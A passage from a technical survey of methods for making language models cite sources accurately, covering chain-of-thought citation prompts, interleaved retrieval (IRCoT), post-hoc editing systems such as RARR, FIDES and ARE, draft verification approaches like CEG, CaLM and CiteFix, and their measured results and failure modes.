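The prompts so far tell the model what to produce but not how to go about it. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Improves Text Generation with Citations in Large Language Models*, suspected that this was one cause of poor citations. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Their prompt contains one worked example in which these steps are:

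1. Decide which passages are relevant to the question.
2. For each relevant passage, write a statement that helps to answer the question, and cite the passage.
3. Where two statements mean the same, keep one and give it both citations.
4. Put the remaining statements in order and join them into the answer.

Because of step 2, every statement has its source as soon as the model writes it, so the model doesn't have to work out afterwards where each part of a sentence came from.

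The main results combine this prompt with a step that adds citations to sentences that have none, but an ablation on ASQA separates their effects. With that step always included, chain-of-thought raised LLaMA-2-70B's citation recall from 63.3 to 70.2, its citation precision from 58.9 to 69.8 and its correctness from 39.6 to 43.9. The smaller LLaMA-2-13B gained 3.7 points of recall. LLaMA-33B, which had no instruction training, already struggled with the task and still did poorly with written reasoning, as its recall rose from 20.2 to 24.4.

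The method is also sensitive to wording. Ji and colleagues described the same procedure in five ways and got quite different scores. Anyone copying the approach should test several versions on their own model.

A related method in *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) has the model plan its answer as a series of questions. Planning consistently improved attribution in experiments on long-form question answering.

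Many newer models reason at length without a special prompt, but it isn't clear how much this helps them cite. In Buchmann and Gurevych's tests on one set of multi-step questions, Phi-4, running without reasoning, found 75.4% of the needed sources, while Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model of similar size, found 69.7%. On another set, Qwen3-14B did better, with 79.7% to Phi-4's 72.2%. These results are weak evidence at most, because the two models differ in many other ways and each score covers only the questions that the model answered correctly.

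### Searching between reasoning steps

For some questions, no single search can find all the evidence. Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, give the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and its Wikipedia page doesn't name the country. A system first has to learn that Mack Rides built it, then look up that company. The question contains nothing that would lead a search engine to the company's page.

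IRCoT alternates between searching and reasoning. It first searches using the question. The model reads the retrieved paragraphs and writes one sentence of reasoning, for example that Mack Rides manufactured the roller coaster in the question. That sentence becomes the next query, which retrieves paragraphs about Mack Rides, and the model writes its next sentence using all the paragraphs retrieved so far.

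If the model writes several sentences at once, the system keeps only the first, because the model wrote the others before the system retrieved evidence for them. The loop ends when a sentence contains the answer or after eight steps, and it collects at most 15 paragraphs. A separate reading step then answers the question from those paragraphs, which worked better than taking the answer directly from the loop's reasoning.

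Khot and colleagues compared IRCoT with a single BM25 search that could return up to 15 paragraphs. With GPT-3, IRCoT found 11.3 to 22.6 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs, depending on the dataset. Its answers, scored by word overlap with the reference answer, improved by 7.1 to 13.2 points on three of the four datasets. Factual errors in the reasoning fell by up to half. The experiments did not measure citations, although a system must find evidence before it can cite it.

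Differences in the search method and the questions may explain why searching along the way helped in IRCoT but hurt in ALCE. IRCoT searches on the question before the model writes anything and keeps the paragraphs it finds, whereas ALCE's version started with no passages and discarded each one after use. Unlike IRCoT's questions, ALCE's don't require a chain of facts, so a second search had less to add.

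As with post-hoc retrieval, a mistake by the model can misdirect IRCoT's search. If the model named the wrong manufacturer, the next search would look for that company. The risk is smaller than with a closed-book answer, since the model has read something before writing each sentence. By 2026, search agents such as the one Hsu, Yang and Lin built had made repeated searching and reading routine.

Li and Ng (2024), in *Think&Cite*, applied the same idea to citations. Before each sentence, the model writes a query for what it wants to say next, retrieves three passages, and may revise the query if they look unhelpful. It then writes the sentence and cites from those passages. (Retrieving more than a few per query helped at first and then made the citations worse.)

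They add a tree search so that one bad sentence doesn't spoil the whole answer. Each node of the tree is a sentence with its query, passages and citations, and a path from the root is a partial answer. The system repeatedly picks a node to extend, tries three possible next sentences, scores the results and passes the scores back up the tree. It picks the node s with the highest value of:

V(s) + w · √( ln N(p) / N(s) )

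V(s) is the average score of the answers that have passed through s, N(s) is how many times the search has visited s, and N(p) is the same count for its parent, p. The second term is larger for nodes the search has rarely visited, and the weight w, set to 0.2, controls how much that term contributes.

With GPT-4o on ASQA, the tree search raised citation recall from 78.2 to 89.5. However, the score that guides the search includes citation recall and precision, measured with the same entailment model that ALCE uses to grade the result. Without that part of the score, recall was 81.3. Most of the apparent gain therefore depends on optimising the metric itself, and some of it may well vanish under human rating, as it did with best-of-four sampling. Correctness, which is a safer measure here because the search doesn't optimise it directly, rose from 42.1 to 50.1 with up to 30 rounds of search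 per question.

### Finding out what went wrong

A bad result from a pipeline like this can have several causes, and each needs a different fix. The easiest check is to look for the expected answer in the passages the model saw. If it isn't there, retrieval failed, and checking further down the list shows whether the answer was ranked too low or missing. On ASQA, GTR's top five passages contained 56.8% of the expected answers and its top 100 contained 78.4%. So 21.6% of the answers were in the list but ranked too low, which a reranker could fix. The other 21.6% weren't in the top 100, and only a better search or a better collection would help.

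If the prompt contained the answer but the model still got the question wrong, other passages may have distracted it. You can test this by removing the irrelevant passages, keeping the one with the answer and running the question again. Gao, Yen and colleagues saw this distraction in ChatGPT's outputs and give it as one explanation for why ChatGPT answered some question sets better with no passages. Replacing the whole set with ideal passages is a less precise test, because it supplies missing evidence as well as removing distractions.

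A model sometimes fails to use good evidence in its prompt. With the five ideal passages, 78.4% of ASQA's expected answers were in the prompt, but ChatGPT's responses contained only 48.9%. Brevity explains some of this gap, as the responses averaged 37 words, compared with 65 for the human reference answers.

Running the same questions without passages shows whether retrieval is changing the answers. On one dataset, Khot and colleagues retrieved 21 points more of the needed paragraphs, but GPT-3's answers didn't improve. It scored about as well with no retrieval, probably because it already knew much of the material. An answer may stay the same because the model ignored the passages or because they agreed with what it remembered. Telling these cases apart requires testing the model with passages edited to contradict what it remembers.

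The last possibility is that the answer is right but the citation is wrong. Buchmann and Gurevych use the term "citation failure" for cases where the documents support the response but the model doesn't cite all the evidence needed to verify it. In a response failure, no combination of the documents supports the response, so changing the citations can't fix it.

Their example question is when there was a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. The answer "1960" is a response failure. The answer "28 March 2004" is a success if the model cites both documents and a citation failure if it leaves one out.

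Ordinary citation recall mixes failures to answer correctly with failures to cite the right evidence. To separate them, Buchmann and Gurevych use questions with known answers and known evidence, and compute recall only over the questions a model answers correctly. They also count only a limited number of citations per answer, so that a model can't do well by citing everything. On MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps, Qwen3-32B cited 62.5% of the evidence overall but 76.1% when its answer was right, so the overall figure understates how well it cites.

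The filtered scores, in per cent, show where citation still fails:

| Model | RepliQA (one document needed) | MuSiQue (two to four) | NeoQA (about two, from invented news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

On the multi-step questions, most models cited too few documents. They usually cited the one that contained the answer and missed those needed for earlier steps, such as the document that identifies Kinshasa as the capital. Finding the exact answer in one document seems to make models more likely to cite just that document. On NeoQA, most models did better on questions about the time between two events, where the answer has to be calculated and appears in neither document.

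A search engine can find some of the missing links because its query can also include the question. Given the question and the correct answer, a dense retriever found 70.4% of the MuSiQue evidence, well above the share that Llama-3.1-8B cited itself. Buchmann and Gurevych also used attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. Attention was best at finding the document that contained the answer, while the retriever was best at finding the earlier links. Across six models and six datasets, combining both signals with the model's own citations improved the results in every case but one.

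## Building a system that answers first and then looks for evidence

The simplest post-hoc retrieval system is the one from the Irish Sea example, which searches with the question and answer together and cites the best passage that contains the answer. Bohnet and colleagues built it with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, which answered from memory after seeing 64 example questions with their answers. They varied the retriever, the number of passages and the way they chose the examples:

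| Retriever | The 64 examples | Passages retrieved | Exact match | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Random | 1 | 39.5 | 46.9 |
| BM25 | Random | 50 | 39.5 | 48.6 |
| BM25 | Similar to the question | 1 | 49.5 | 47.8 |
| BM25 | Similar to the question | 50 | 49.5 | 49.1 |
| GTR (dense) | Random | 1 | 39.5 | 47.4 |
| GTR (dense) | Random | 50 | 39.5 | 51.9 |
| GTR (dense) | Similar to the question | 1 | 49.5 | 49.4 |
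| GTR (dense) | Similar to the question | 50 | 49.5 | 55.6 |

The AIS scores have standard errors of about 1.6. The best dense setup beat the best keyword setup by 6.5 points, a much smaller gap than the 17 points in the retrieve-then-read systems. The gap is probably smaller because the answer gives BM25 search terms that the question lacked.

Retrieving 50 passages and keeping one that contains the answer raised scores by 4.5 to 6.2 points with GTR but by less than two with BM25. BM25's top passage usually shares words with the answer already, whereas a dense retriever like GTR can rank a related passage first even if it doesn't contain the answer.

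Choosing examples similar to the question raised exact match by 10 points, but with 50 passages it raised AIS by only 0.5 points for BM25 and 3.7 for GTR. Perhaps the similar examples mostly taught PaLM to word its answers like the answer key, which affects exact match much more than human ratings. With random examples and BM25, the system scored 48.6 using only 64 labelled questions and no training.

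It did need a very large model. PaLM's exact match on these questions was 14.6% with 8 billion parameters and 39.6% with 540 billion.

When Bohnet and colleagues picked the passage by its entailment score instead of testing for the answer string, AIS rose from 55.6 to 59.0.

### RARR: questioning the draft and editing it

A single query can't cover a paragraph with several facts very well, and the simple design has no way to fix a wrong answer. RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision) addresses both problems. Gao, Dai and colleagues built it from PaLM, ordinary web search and a handful of worked examples. It works on a finished draft in five steps:

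1. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the draft that needs checking. The prompt has six worked examples. The system runs this step three times and pools the questions to get better coverage.
2. For each question, Google Search returns five web pages. The system slides a four-sentence window over each page, and a relevance model picks the one snippet that best matches the question.
3. PaLM checks whether the draft and the snippet imply the same answer to that question.
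4. If they disagree, PaLM edits the draft to match the snippet, changing as little as possible. If they agree, the draft stays as it is. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for every question, each time on the latest version of the draft.
5. The system selects up to five snippets to show alongside the final text.

Steps 3 and 4 use chain-of-thought prompting. For the agreement test, the model writes down the answers implied by the draft and by the snippet before it gives a verdict. In one example from the prompt, the draft gives 45 minutes as the time between switches of a sleeper's nostrils, while the article gives about two hours. For the edit, the model identifies the part that is wrong ("45 minutes") before rewriting the text, which helps keep the change small. The system also rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original.

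For step 5, the system tries every set A of at most five snippets and keeps the one with the highest value of:

Cover(A) = Σ over questions qᵢ of [ max over snippets e in A of S(qᵢ, e) ]

S(qᵢ, e) is the relevance model's score for snippet e on question qᵢ, so a good set has at least one relevant snippet for each question. Because the score measures relevance rather than support, the final five can include a snippet that contradicts a sentence the editor failed to fix.

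The draft that misdated the Indian pay commission's report illustrates the steps. Suppose one of the questions is "When did the 7th Central Pay Commission submit its report?" The search finds a snippet that gives the date as 19 November 2015. The model writes that the draft implies 2016 and the snippet implies 2015, and concludes that they disagree. It then identifies "2016" as the error and replaces it with "2015". Questions about who headed the commission and what year it was created should lead to no change, because the same snippet confirms both. Human raters judged that the evidence supported one of the draft's two sentences before the edit and both afterwards.

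### What the editing achieved

Gao, Dai and colleagues compared RARR with EFEC, a smaller model that James Thorne and Andreas Vlachos had fine-tuned to correct claims from Wikipedia. They gave EFEC the evidence that RARR had found, so the comparison is mainly between two ways of editing. These are the results, with attribution judged by human raters:

| Drafts | Editor | Attribution before → after | Preservation |
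|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to Natural Questions | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 10.4 |
| | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 83.1 |
| PaLM's reasoning on yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 3.8 |
| | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 84.6 |
| Dialogue answers from LaMDA, a Google chat model | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 23.7 |
| | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 78.1 |

EFEC tends to delete text, probably because it was trained on single sentences. Gao, Dai and colleagues expect it to do much better with longer training examples, so the result is only weak evidence about trained editors in general, which later sections cover.

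RARR improved attribution modestly. After editing, more than half of the sentences in the Natural Questions answers still lacked full support. However, when a draft already had near-perfect attribution, RARR left it unchanged in 90% of cases.

The edits also raised accuracy on Natural Questions by roughly 5%, measured on short answers that PaLM extracted from the revised text. On the yes/no questions, every editor lowered accuracy, by up to 2.6%.

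Removing the agreement test lowered attribution after editing, as scored by the entailment model, from 54.9 to 50.6 on Natural Questions, and the editor made more needless changes. In one case, a draft said that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. A snippet described ballast water as a major route for invasive marine species in general. Without the agreement test, the editor replaced the currents with ballast water, although the snippet didn't mention this starfish.

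Editing is also the step that most needs a large model. When a 62-billion-parameter PaLM wrote the questions, attribution on Natural Questions was almost unchanged (54.6), but it dropped to 49.9 when the smaller model also did the editing. The smaller model isn't always good enough to write the questions, though, since results on the yes/no questions fell by 4.6 points.

### Why the wording of the query matters

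RARR searches with questions generated from the draft, which takes more work than searching with the draft itself. Gao, Dai and colleagues tested two versions of the simpler method. Using the whole draft as one query gave an automatic attribution score of only 47.2 on Natural Questions, against 54.9 with generated questions. Using each sentence as a query scored 52.1 and nearly matched generated questions on the F1 score that combines attribution with preservation (67.8 against 68.1).

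Sentence queries were less reliable in other tests. PaLM's drafts often read like Wikipedia, so its sentences closely matched Wikipedia pages. When Gao, Dai and colleagues excluded Wikipedia from the search, the F1 score fell to 60.3 with sentence queries and to 64.3 with questions. The dialogue answers are full of pronouns, which are nearly useless in a search. On these answers, sentence queries raised attribution by less than a point, while questions raised it by more than ten.

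Searching with a sentence from the draft tends to confirm whatever the draft says, because pages that make the same claim match the sentence best. Gao, Dai and colleagues call this confirmation bias. In their example, the draft says that Georgia is called the Peach State but California grows the most peaches. Searching with that sentence found an article that agreed. The question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California, so RARR had to change more of the draft.

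The draft in this example was right, so RARR's neutral question led it to replace a true statement with a false one. The USDA Economic Research Service put the 2022 peach harvest at 475,000 tons in California and 67,400 in South Carolina. California was still first in 2025, with about 528,000 tons, according to *Celebrating California Peaches on National Peach Day* (2026), a post by the state's Department of Food and Agriculture.

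Leading queries are still a concern, because searching with a sentence from the draft would have found text that agreed with it just as easily if the sentence had been wrong. A neutral query may find contrary evidence, but the system also needs a way to decide whether to trust that evidence. RARR is designed to favor the retrieved snippet over the draft whenever they disagree.

How much a slanted query matters depends on what happens after the search. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025), a small Llama model wrote three imaginary fact-checking passages for each of 500 claims, one supporting the claim, one refuting it and one balanced. A fact-checking system then used each passage as a search query. Any two of the three searches had only 42–56% of their combined results in common, but the system's final verdicts barely changed. That system based each verdict on several pieces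 of evidence, whereas RARR keeps one snippet per question, so a single bad search can harm its results more.

Search agents can be much more vulnerable. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave recent models a small collection of documents about invented people and events. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna by 43.5 percentage points and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 42. Both models also became far less likely to find any document that contradicted the suggestion. GLM-5 found such documents as often as it did without the suggestion, but its accuracy fell by 21 points. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were essentially unaffected.

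In post-hoc retrieval, the wrong suggestion would come from the model's own draft, and it might have a larger or smaller effect than a user's suggestion. This is easy to test by planting a known error in some drafts, then checking whether the search finds a page that contradicts it and whether the system corrects the draft.

### Searching for one fact at a time

Generated questions can miss parts of the draft answer. When Gao, Dai and colleagues inspected 40 drafts, the questions covered everything in just over 80% of them. In *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model wrote three questions about an answer on Mount Rainier. One was about the mountain's height, which the answer didn't mention, and none covered the answer's discussion of why the mountain is so dangerous.

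Their system, FIDES, splits the answer into single facts and uses each fact as a query. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the answer into sentences and replaces pronouns with names, so "It is considered one of the most dangerous volcanoes" becomes a sentence about Mount Rainier.
2. The model splits each sentence into facts. The sentence about the volcano also says that it is close to heavily populated areas, which is a separate fact and may need a separate source.
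3. For each fact, the system searches the web and keeps the best four-sentence snippet, much as RARR does.
4. A model compares the fact with the snippet and, if they conflict, edits the answer. In the example, it moves Mount Rainier from Oregon to Washington.
5. The system gathers the snippets for all the facts in a sentence, removes duplicates and attaches them to that sentence.

Step 5, which the paper calls evidence aggregation, gives the reader a set of sources for each sentence, whereas RARR returns one list for the whole text. This step also allows two snippets to jointly support a sentence.

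Yan, Chen and colleagues compared the systems on 150 questions from each dataset. Recall here is RARR's automatic attribution score, and precision is the share of the retrieved text that supports at least one sentence. With GPT-3.5 running every step, the results were:

| Questions | System | Recall before → after editing | Precision after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | RARR | 50.8 → 55.6 | 51.4 |
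| | FIDES | 66.5 → 68.1 | 75.1 |
| StrategyQA | RARR | 28.1 → 32.5 | 29.2 |
| | FIDES | 47.9 → 49.0 | 58.3 |
| HotpotQA (needs several documents) | RARR | 38.4 → 51.9 | 42.2 |
| | FIDES | 60.8 → 61.7 | 67.5 |

FIDES was well ahead before either system edited anything, and its editing added less than two points of recall. Its advantage therefore comes from finding and grouping the evidence.

An ablation helps separate those two effects. When FIDES searched with questions but still grouped the evidence by sentence, it scored 56.4 for recall and 64.6 for precision on Natural Questions. Its recall was about the same as RARR's, so most of the improvement in recall seems to come from searching with facts. Grouping probably explains much of the improvement in precision. Replacing pronouns made a smaller difference. Without that instruction, recall fell from 68.1 to 66.6 and precision from 75.1 to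 71.4.

These recall and precision scores don't distinguish between FIDES finding better evidence and finding evidence that just agrees with the draft. A fact is a statement, so using it as a query invites the same confirmation bias as using a sentence. If the draft contains a common mistake and the search finds a page that repeats it, both scores go up.

The results also look weaker when an answer counts only if all of it passes. FIDES then succeeded on 50% of Natural Questions, RARR on 34.9%, and the simple method with a single query on 42%. On HotpotQA, FIDES succeeded on only 20%.

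### An earlier version that searches again

FIDES followed ARE, a system that Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) described in *Atomic Fact Decomposition Helps Attributed Question Answering*. ARE uses a small model fine-tuned to split answers into clauses and then into facts. Its verifier decides whether the evidence supports the fact, shows that the fact needs editing, or is irrelevant. If the evidence is irrelevant, ARE rewrites the fact with more detail and searches again, for instance by expanding "Tom Brady" to his full name. On Natural Questions, removing this second search lowered recall from 69 to 61.

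ARE also edits the isolated fact instead of the whole answer. If the answer credits Brady with six Super Bowl titles and the evidence gives seven, the editor receives only the short statement about the titles. Another prompt then merges the corrected facts back into sentences, using the original answer as a guide. Without the clauses, the model failed to match each fact to its place in the answer during this step, and preservation fell from 91% to 58.5%.

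With GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, ARE slightly outperformed RARR on both recall (67.0 against 64.9) and preservation (91.0 against 86.8). On the paper's own precision measure, ARE scored 75.6 and RARR 5.8. This measure requires the evidence for a clause to support the whole clause, but RARR doesn't group its evidence by clause. Most of the precision gap came from this difference in grouping. When Yan, Wang and colleagues grouped RARR's evidence by clause, its precision rose to 64.6, although its recall fell to 49.9.

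### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Splitting an answer into facts is fairly reliable. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, includes a manual check of 120 text segments that a model had split into claims. Eleven had problems, most of them minor, such as a slight change of meaning or an unresolved pronoun. But Sancheti, Goswami and Srinivasan (2024), in *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension*, found that ChatGPT sometimes split simple sentences too far or invented facts that weren't in them.

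The system looks for supporting sentences in a document that the user supplies. For each fact in the answer, it adds whichever sentence raises the entailment score most, and it stops when the next one would add less than 0.3. This avoids testing every combination of sentences. On answers from commercial search engines, the F1 score for up to four citations per sentence was 49.9. It fell to 41.1 without splitting the answer into facts and to 27.6 without the step-by-step selection. An ordinary reranker was better at finding a single supporting sentence, scoring 59.3 against the system's 45.9.

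Whether splitting a claim improves the final judgement depends on the evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part had its own evidence and a reliable label. When the labels were noisy and the evidence was for the claim as a whole, splitting could make no difference or make the judgement worse. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that earlier studies found no consistent benefit across texts of different lengths and verifiers of different strengths.

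One reason is that a fact can lose its context. In ARE's tests, a sentence about the first book in the *Hunger Games* series became "The first book was published in 2008", and the search returned a page about a 2008 prize for first novels. But putting context back into every fact makes the facts less separate. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) avoids this trade-off by searching for the parts of a claim, then scoring the evidence against the full claim. A similar method would suit an attributed answer, with the system searching for each fact and then checking the collected evidence against the original sentence.

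### How these systems fail

Some bad edits come from evidence about something else. One draft correctly said that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. RARR found a page advertising the series on MeTV, which shows reruns, and changed the network to MeTV but left the dates alone. The agreement test compared two answers to "which network?" without checking that they referred to the same period. An edited detail that no longer fits the dates or names around it is a sign of this error.

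Common names cause a similar problem. When the draft was a news summary about a little-known person, RARR's searches often found someone else with the same name. The automatic attribution score for such summaries fell from 18.3 to 16.9 after editing.

An edit can also correct a fact without correcting the conclusion drawn from it. According to one draft, Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged.

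Editing single facts doesn't prevent this. Yan, Wang and colleagues present one of ARE's revisions as a success because it corrected the singer of "Daddy's Little Girl" from Kellie Pickler to Al Martino. But the revised text still dates the song to 2006 and places it on "her" debut album, *Small Town Girl*, which is Pickler's. Contradictions like these are easy to spot when reading the whole answer, so a final consistency check should catch many of them, but none of the three editing systems includes one.

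Unsupported claims tend to remain because RARR edits a claim only when it finds evidence that contradicts it. If the search finds nothing relevant, an invented claim stays in. High preservation combined with low attribution is a sign of this problem. On PaLM's answers to ELI5 questions, for example, RARR preserved 97.2% of the text and raised attribution only from 18.5 to 18.9. Many of those answers were opinions, and some rested on a false premise and needed a complete rewrite, which RARR's limit on edit size prevents. Gao, Dai and colleagues recommend showing readers which parts remain unsupported, so that a few citations don't make the whole text seem credible.

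Missing evidence doesn't always mean that a claim is false. Few people would write that video games require electricity, so a search for that claim returns pages on related topics. RARR's search worked best for distinct people, films and events and worst for general or abstract statements. A system that deleted every unsupported sentence would lose many harmless ones.

The verifier makes mistakes too. In ARE's tests, it accepted a statement that 19 EU countries use the euro, although the number in the evidence was 20. In a manual check of 50 samples, Yan, Wang and colleagues found that the verifier labelled evidence as irrelevant in 23.1% of the cases where it should have called for an edit. FIDES shows that such errors sometimes left scores unchanged or lower after editing. Among the editors, Llama 3 produced the fewest abnormal revisions and GPT-3.5 the most.

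This checking takes time. With Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) on four GPUs, RARR took an average of 55 seconds, six searches and seven model calls per answer. ARE took 41 seconds, with about five searches and five calls. It also used fewer tokens per answer (5,340 versus 7,371), mainly because it produced fewer queries.

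## Systems that retrieve first and check the draft afterwards

A system can combine the two orders by retrieving passages, having the model write a draft from them, and then checking the draft's citations in a separate step. Reading the passages first gives the model facts it may not remember. The later check can take very little computation if it only moves citations, or it can have the model write a new answer.

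### Regenerating unsupported claims

Citation-enhanced generation (CEG) is a borderline case, because the model writes its first draft from memory. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots*, designed it to work as follows:

1. The model answers the question without any passages.
2. The system splits the answer into sentences and uses each one as a query. It keeps up to about five Wikipedia passages per sentence.
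3. A language model judges each sentence against its passages. If the sentence passes, the passages become its citation.
4. If any sentence fails, the model gets the question, its earlier answer, the failed sentences and the passages, and writes a new answer. The cycle repeats until every sentence passes or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

The model has read evidence by the time it writes the second draft. A full rewrite can correct both a fact and the conclusion based on it, which RARR's small edits often can't, but it can also change sentences that needed no correction.

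The judge in step 3 misses some errors and flags some true statements. On a set of chatbot answers that people had labelled, CEG with GPT-4 flagged 54% of the false statements and 14.5% of the true ones. Without passages, GPT-4 flagged only 31% of the false statements.

Some false alarms occur because the search misses supporting passages. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 reword 1,000 Wikipedia passages as claims, then searched for each claim among 64 million passages. GPT-4 found support in the top ten results for 76% of the claims. Human annotators judged that the original passages supported 94% of a sample of the claims, so CEG would send a fair number of well-founded claims back for rewriting.

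They tested the rewriting step only on a task in which ChatGPT chose between a correct answer and an invented one. Accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, but one of their examples casts some doubt on the gain. The question was which low-cost airline has its headquarters in Sydney. ChatGPT wrote that Jetstar is based in Melbourne and chose Tiger Airways. The judge flagged the sentence about Jetstar, even though the retrieved passage also puts the airline in Melbourne. On the second try, ChatGPT repeated this claim but chose Jetstar, which matched the answer key.

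The added work grows with the length of the answer. A six-sentence answer needs six searches and six judgements per round, plus a new draft whenever a sentence fails.

### Answering again from the cited passages alone

*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the passages cited in a draft are enough to produce the same answer. A large model reads five retrieved passages and writes an answer with citations. A smaller verifier model, given the question and only the passages that the draft cites, then writes its own answer. The system compares the two answers with ROUGE-2, a measure of how many two-word sequences they share. If the overlap is above a threshold (0.5 on ASQA, 0.25 on ELI5), the draft becomes the final answer.

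If the overlap is too low, the system keeps the statements that both answers contain, with their passages. It adds the next search results until there are five passages again, and the large model corrects and completes the draft. After four rounds the system returns the latest draft even if it hasn't passed.

One example is the question "Who sings Don't Tell Me What to Do?" The first draft named only Pam Tillis and cited three passages. The verifier found in those passages that Marty Stuart had also recorded the song, and the large model added this in the second round. Both models still missed a third act, Baby Animals, which one of the cited passages mentions.

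These are the results with GPT-3.5 and with text-unicorn, a Google model, compared with a single draft from five passages:

| Questions | Large model | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | GPT-3.5 | 41.9 → 45.0 | 77.9 → 78.0 | 73.1 → 72.6 |
| ASQA | text-unicorn | 39.8 → 44.2 | 68.0 → 72.4 | 69.4 → 70.6 |
| ELI5 | GPT-3.5 | 12.9 → 12.9 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 44.6 → 46.6 |
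| ELI5 | text-unicorn | 12.2 → 12.0 | 32.1 → 43.6 | 35.4 → 46.3 |

The gains are uneven. GPT-3.5's citations on ASQA hardly changed, while text-unicorn's on ELI5, which started out much worse, improved by 11 points.

CaLM's citations seem to improve because the verifier reads only the cited passages. On QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, CaLM raised text-unicorn's citation recall from 25.2 to 28.3. When the verifier could read everything the large model had read, recall was only 25.7.

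The verifier's size mattered less. The average score on QAMPARI was 27.5 with a 13-billion-parameter verifier, 26.4 with a 70-billion one and 27.2 when text-unicorn checked itself, against 24.6 with no check. Hsu and colleagues argue for a small verifier because it relies less on its memory and so is more likely to fail when the citations are poor. Given how close the three scores are, a better reason to use one is that it takes less compute.

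CaLM makes up to four calls to the large model and three to the verifier, while a single draft takes one call. Most of the gain comes in the first two or three rounds.

The two models can also make the same mistake. For a question about films that John Carpenter both directed and scored, the first draft included *The Thing*, which one of the passages lists as an exception, and the verifier left it out. In the second round, the large model included *The Thing* again, this time citing a passage that says only that Carpenter composed the music for most of his films. The verifier received only that passage and accepted the answer.

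### Moving citations without changing the text

Often the text of an answer is fine but it cites the wrong document. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) audited a question-answering product they were developing at Amazon. With one of the models they tried, "Model C", about 80% of the facts that their citations didn't support were in another retrieved document.

CiteFix cuts the answer into stretches of text that end in citations. If a stretch has two citations, the system replaces them with the two retrieved documents that match it best. One version scores the match between a stretch x and a document d like this:

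f(x, d) = 0.8 · keyword(x, d) + 0.2 · r(q, d)

Here keyword(x, d) counts the words they share, and r(q, d) is the retriever's score for the document on the user's question q. Another version compares words by meaning, using a model fine-tuned on pairs of supporting and non-supporting documents. A third asks a language model to pick the document. For Model C, the results relative to no correction were:

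| Matching method | Change in answer accuracy | Change in facts correctly cited | Delay per stretch (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | +12.7% | +12.0% | 0.014 s |
| Shared words and retriever score | +15.5% | +13.6% | 0.015 s |
| Meaning, fine-tuned model | +15.8% | +13.7% | 0.389 s |
| Language model | +1.9% | +7.0% | 1.586 s |

An answer counts as accurate only if human auditors score it at least 0.8 on each of five measures, including completeness and support from the citations. The corrected Model C did better than an uncorrected model that cost 12 times as much. However, the test had only 50 questions, so a 15.8% gain is at most eight additional accurate answers.

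The best method also depends on the model. Model B already cited well, and rematching its citations by shared words and retriever score reduced its advantage over uncorrected Model C from 21% to 10.5%. CiteFix always picks the best match again, so it can replace a correct citation with one to a document that shares more words.

CiteFix can't change the number of citations. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles and can add or remove citations. Its auditor deletes links to pages outside the evidence set, adds a citation to an uncited sentence if an entailment model finds support for it, and removes redundant citations.

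Sentences that combine several sources are harder to repair. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) suggests that many of them go uncited because systems look for one source that supports the whole sentence. Testing every combination of sources soon takes a lot of computation, since ten documents and up to three citations per sentence already give 175 combinations.

Still, re-matching could improve the citations for many claims. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, pages retrieved but not cited accounted for 14% to 53% of all claims, depending on the platform and setting.

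### A separate citation step in a research product

Research agents search many times and write long reports, so they have far more citations to get right. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes how its product, Claude Research, works. A lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and return their findings. When the lead agent has enough material, the research loop ends, and a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the report and the documents to place the citations.

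This division lets the lead agent concentrate on the content, but there is little public evidence of how much it improves the citations. The published figures, summarised in ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, cover the whole system, which did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal research tasks and used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat.

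Other designs check earlier or leave the check to developers. *DeepSurvey* (2026), a system that writes literature surveys, verifies the citations after each paragraph and rewrites the paragraph if it finds errors. OpenAI's developer guide *Citation Formatting* tells developers to validate citations before users see them.

### An audit of 14 models

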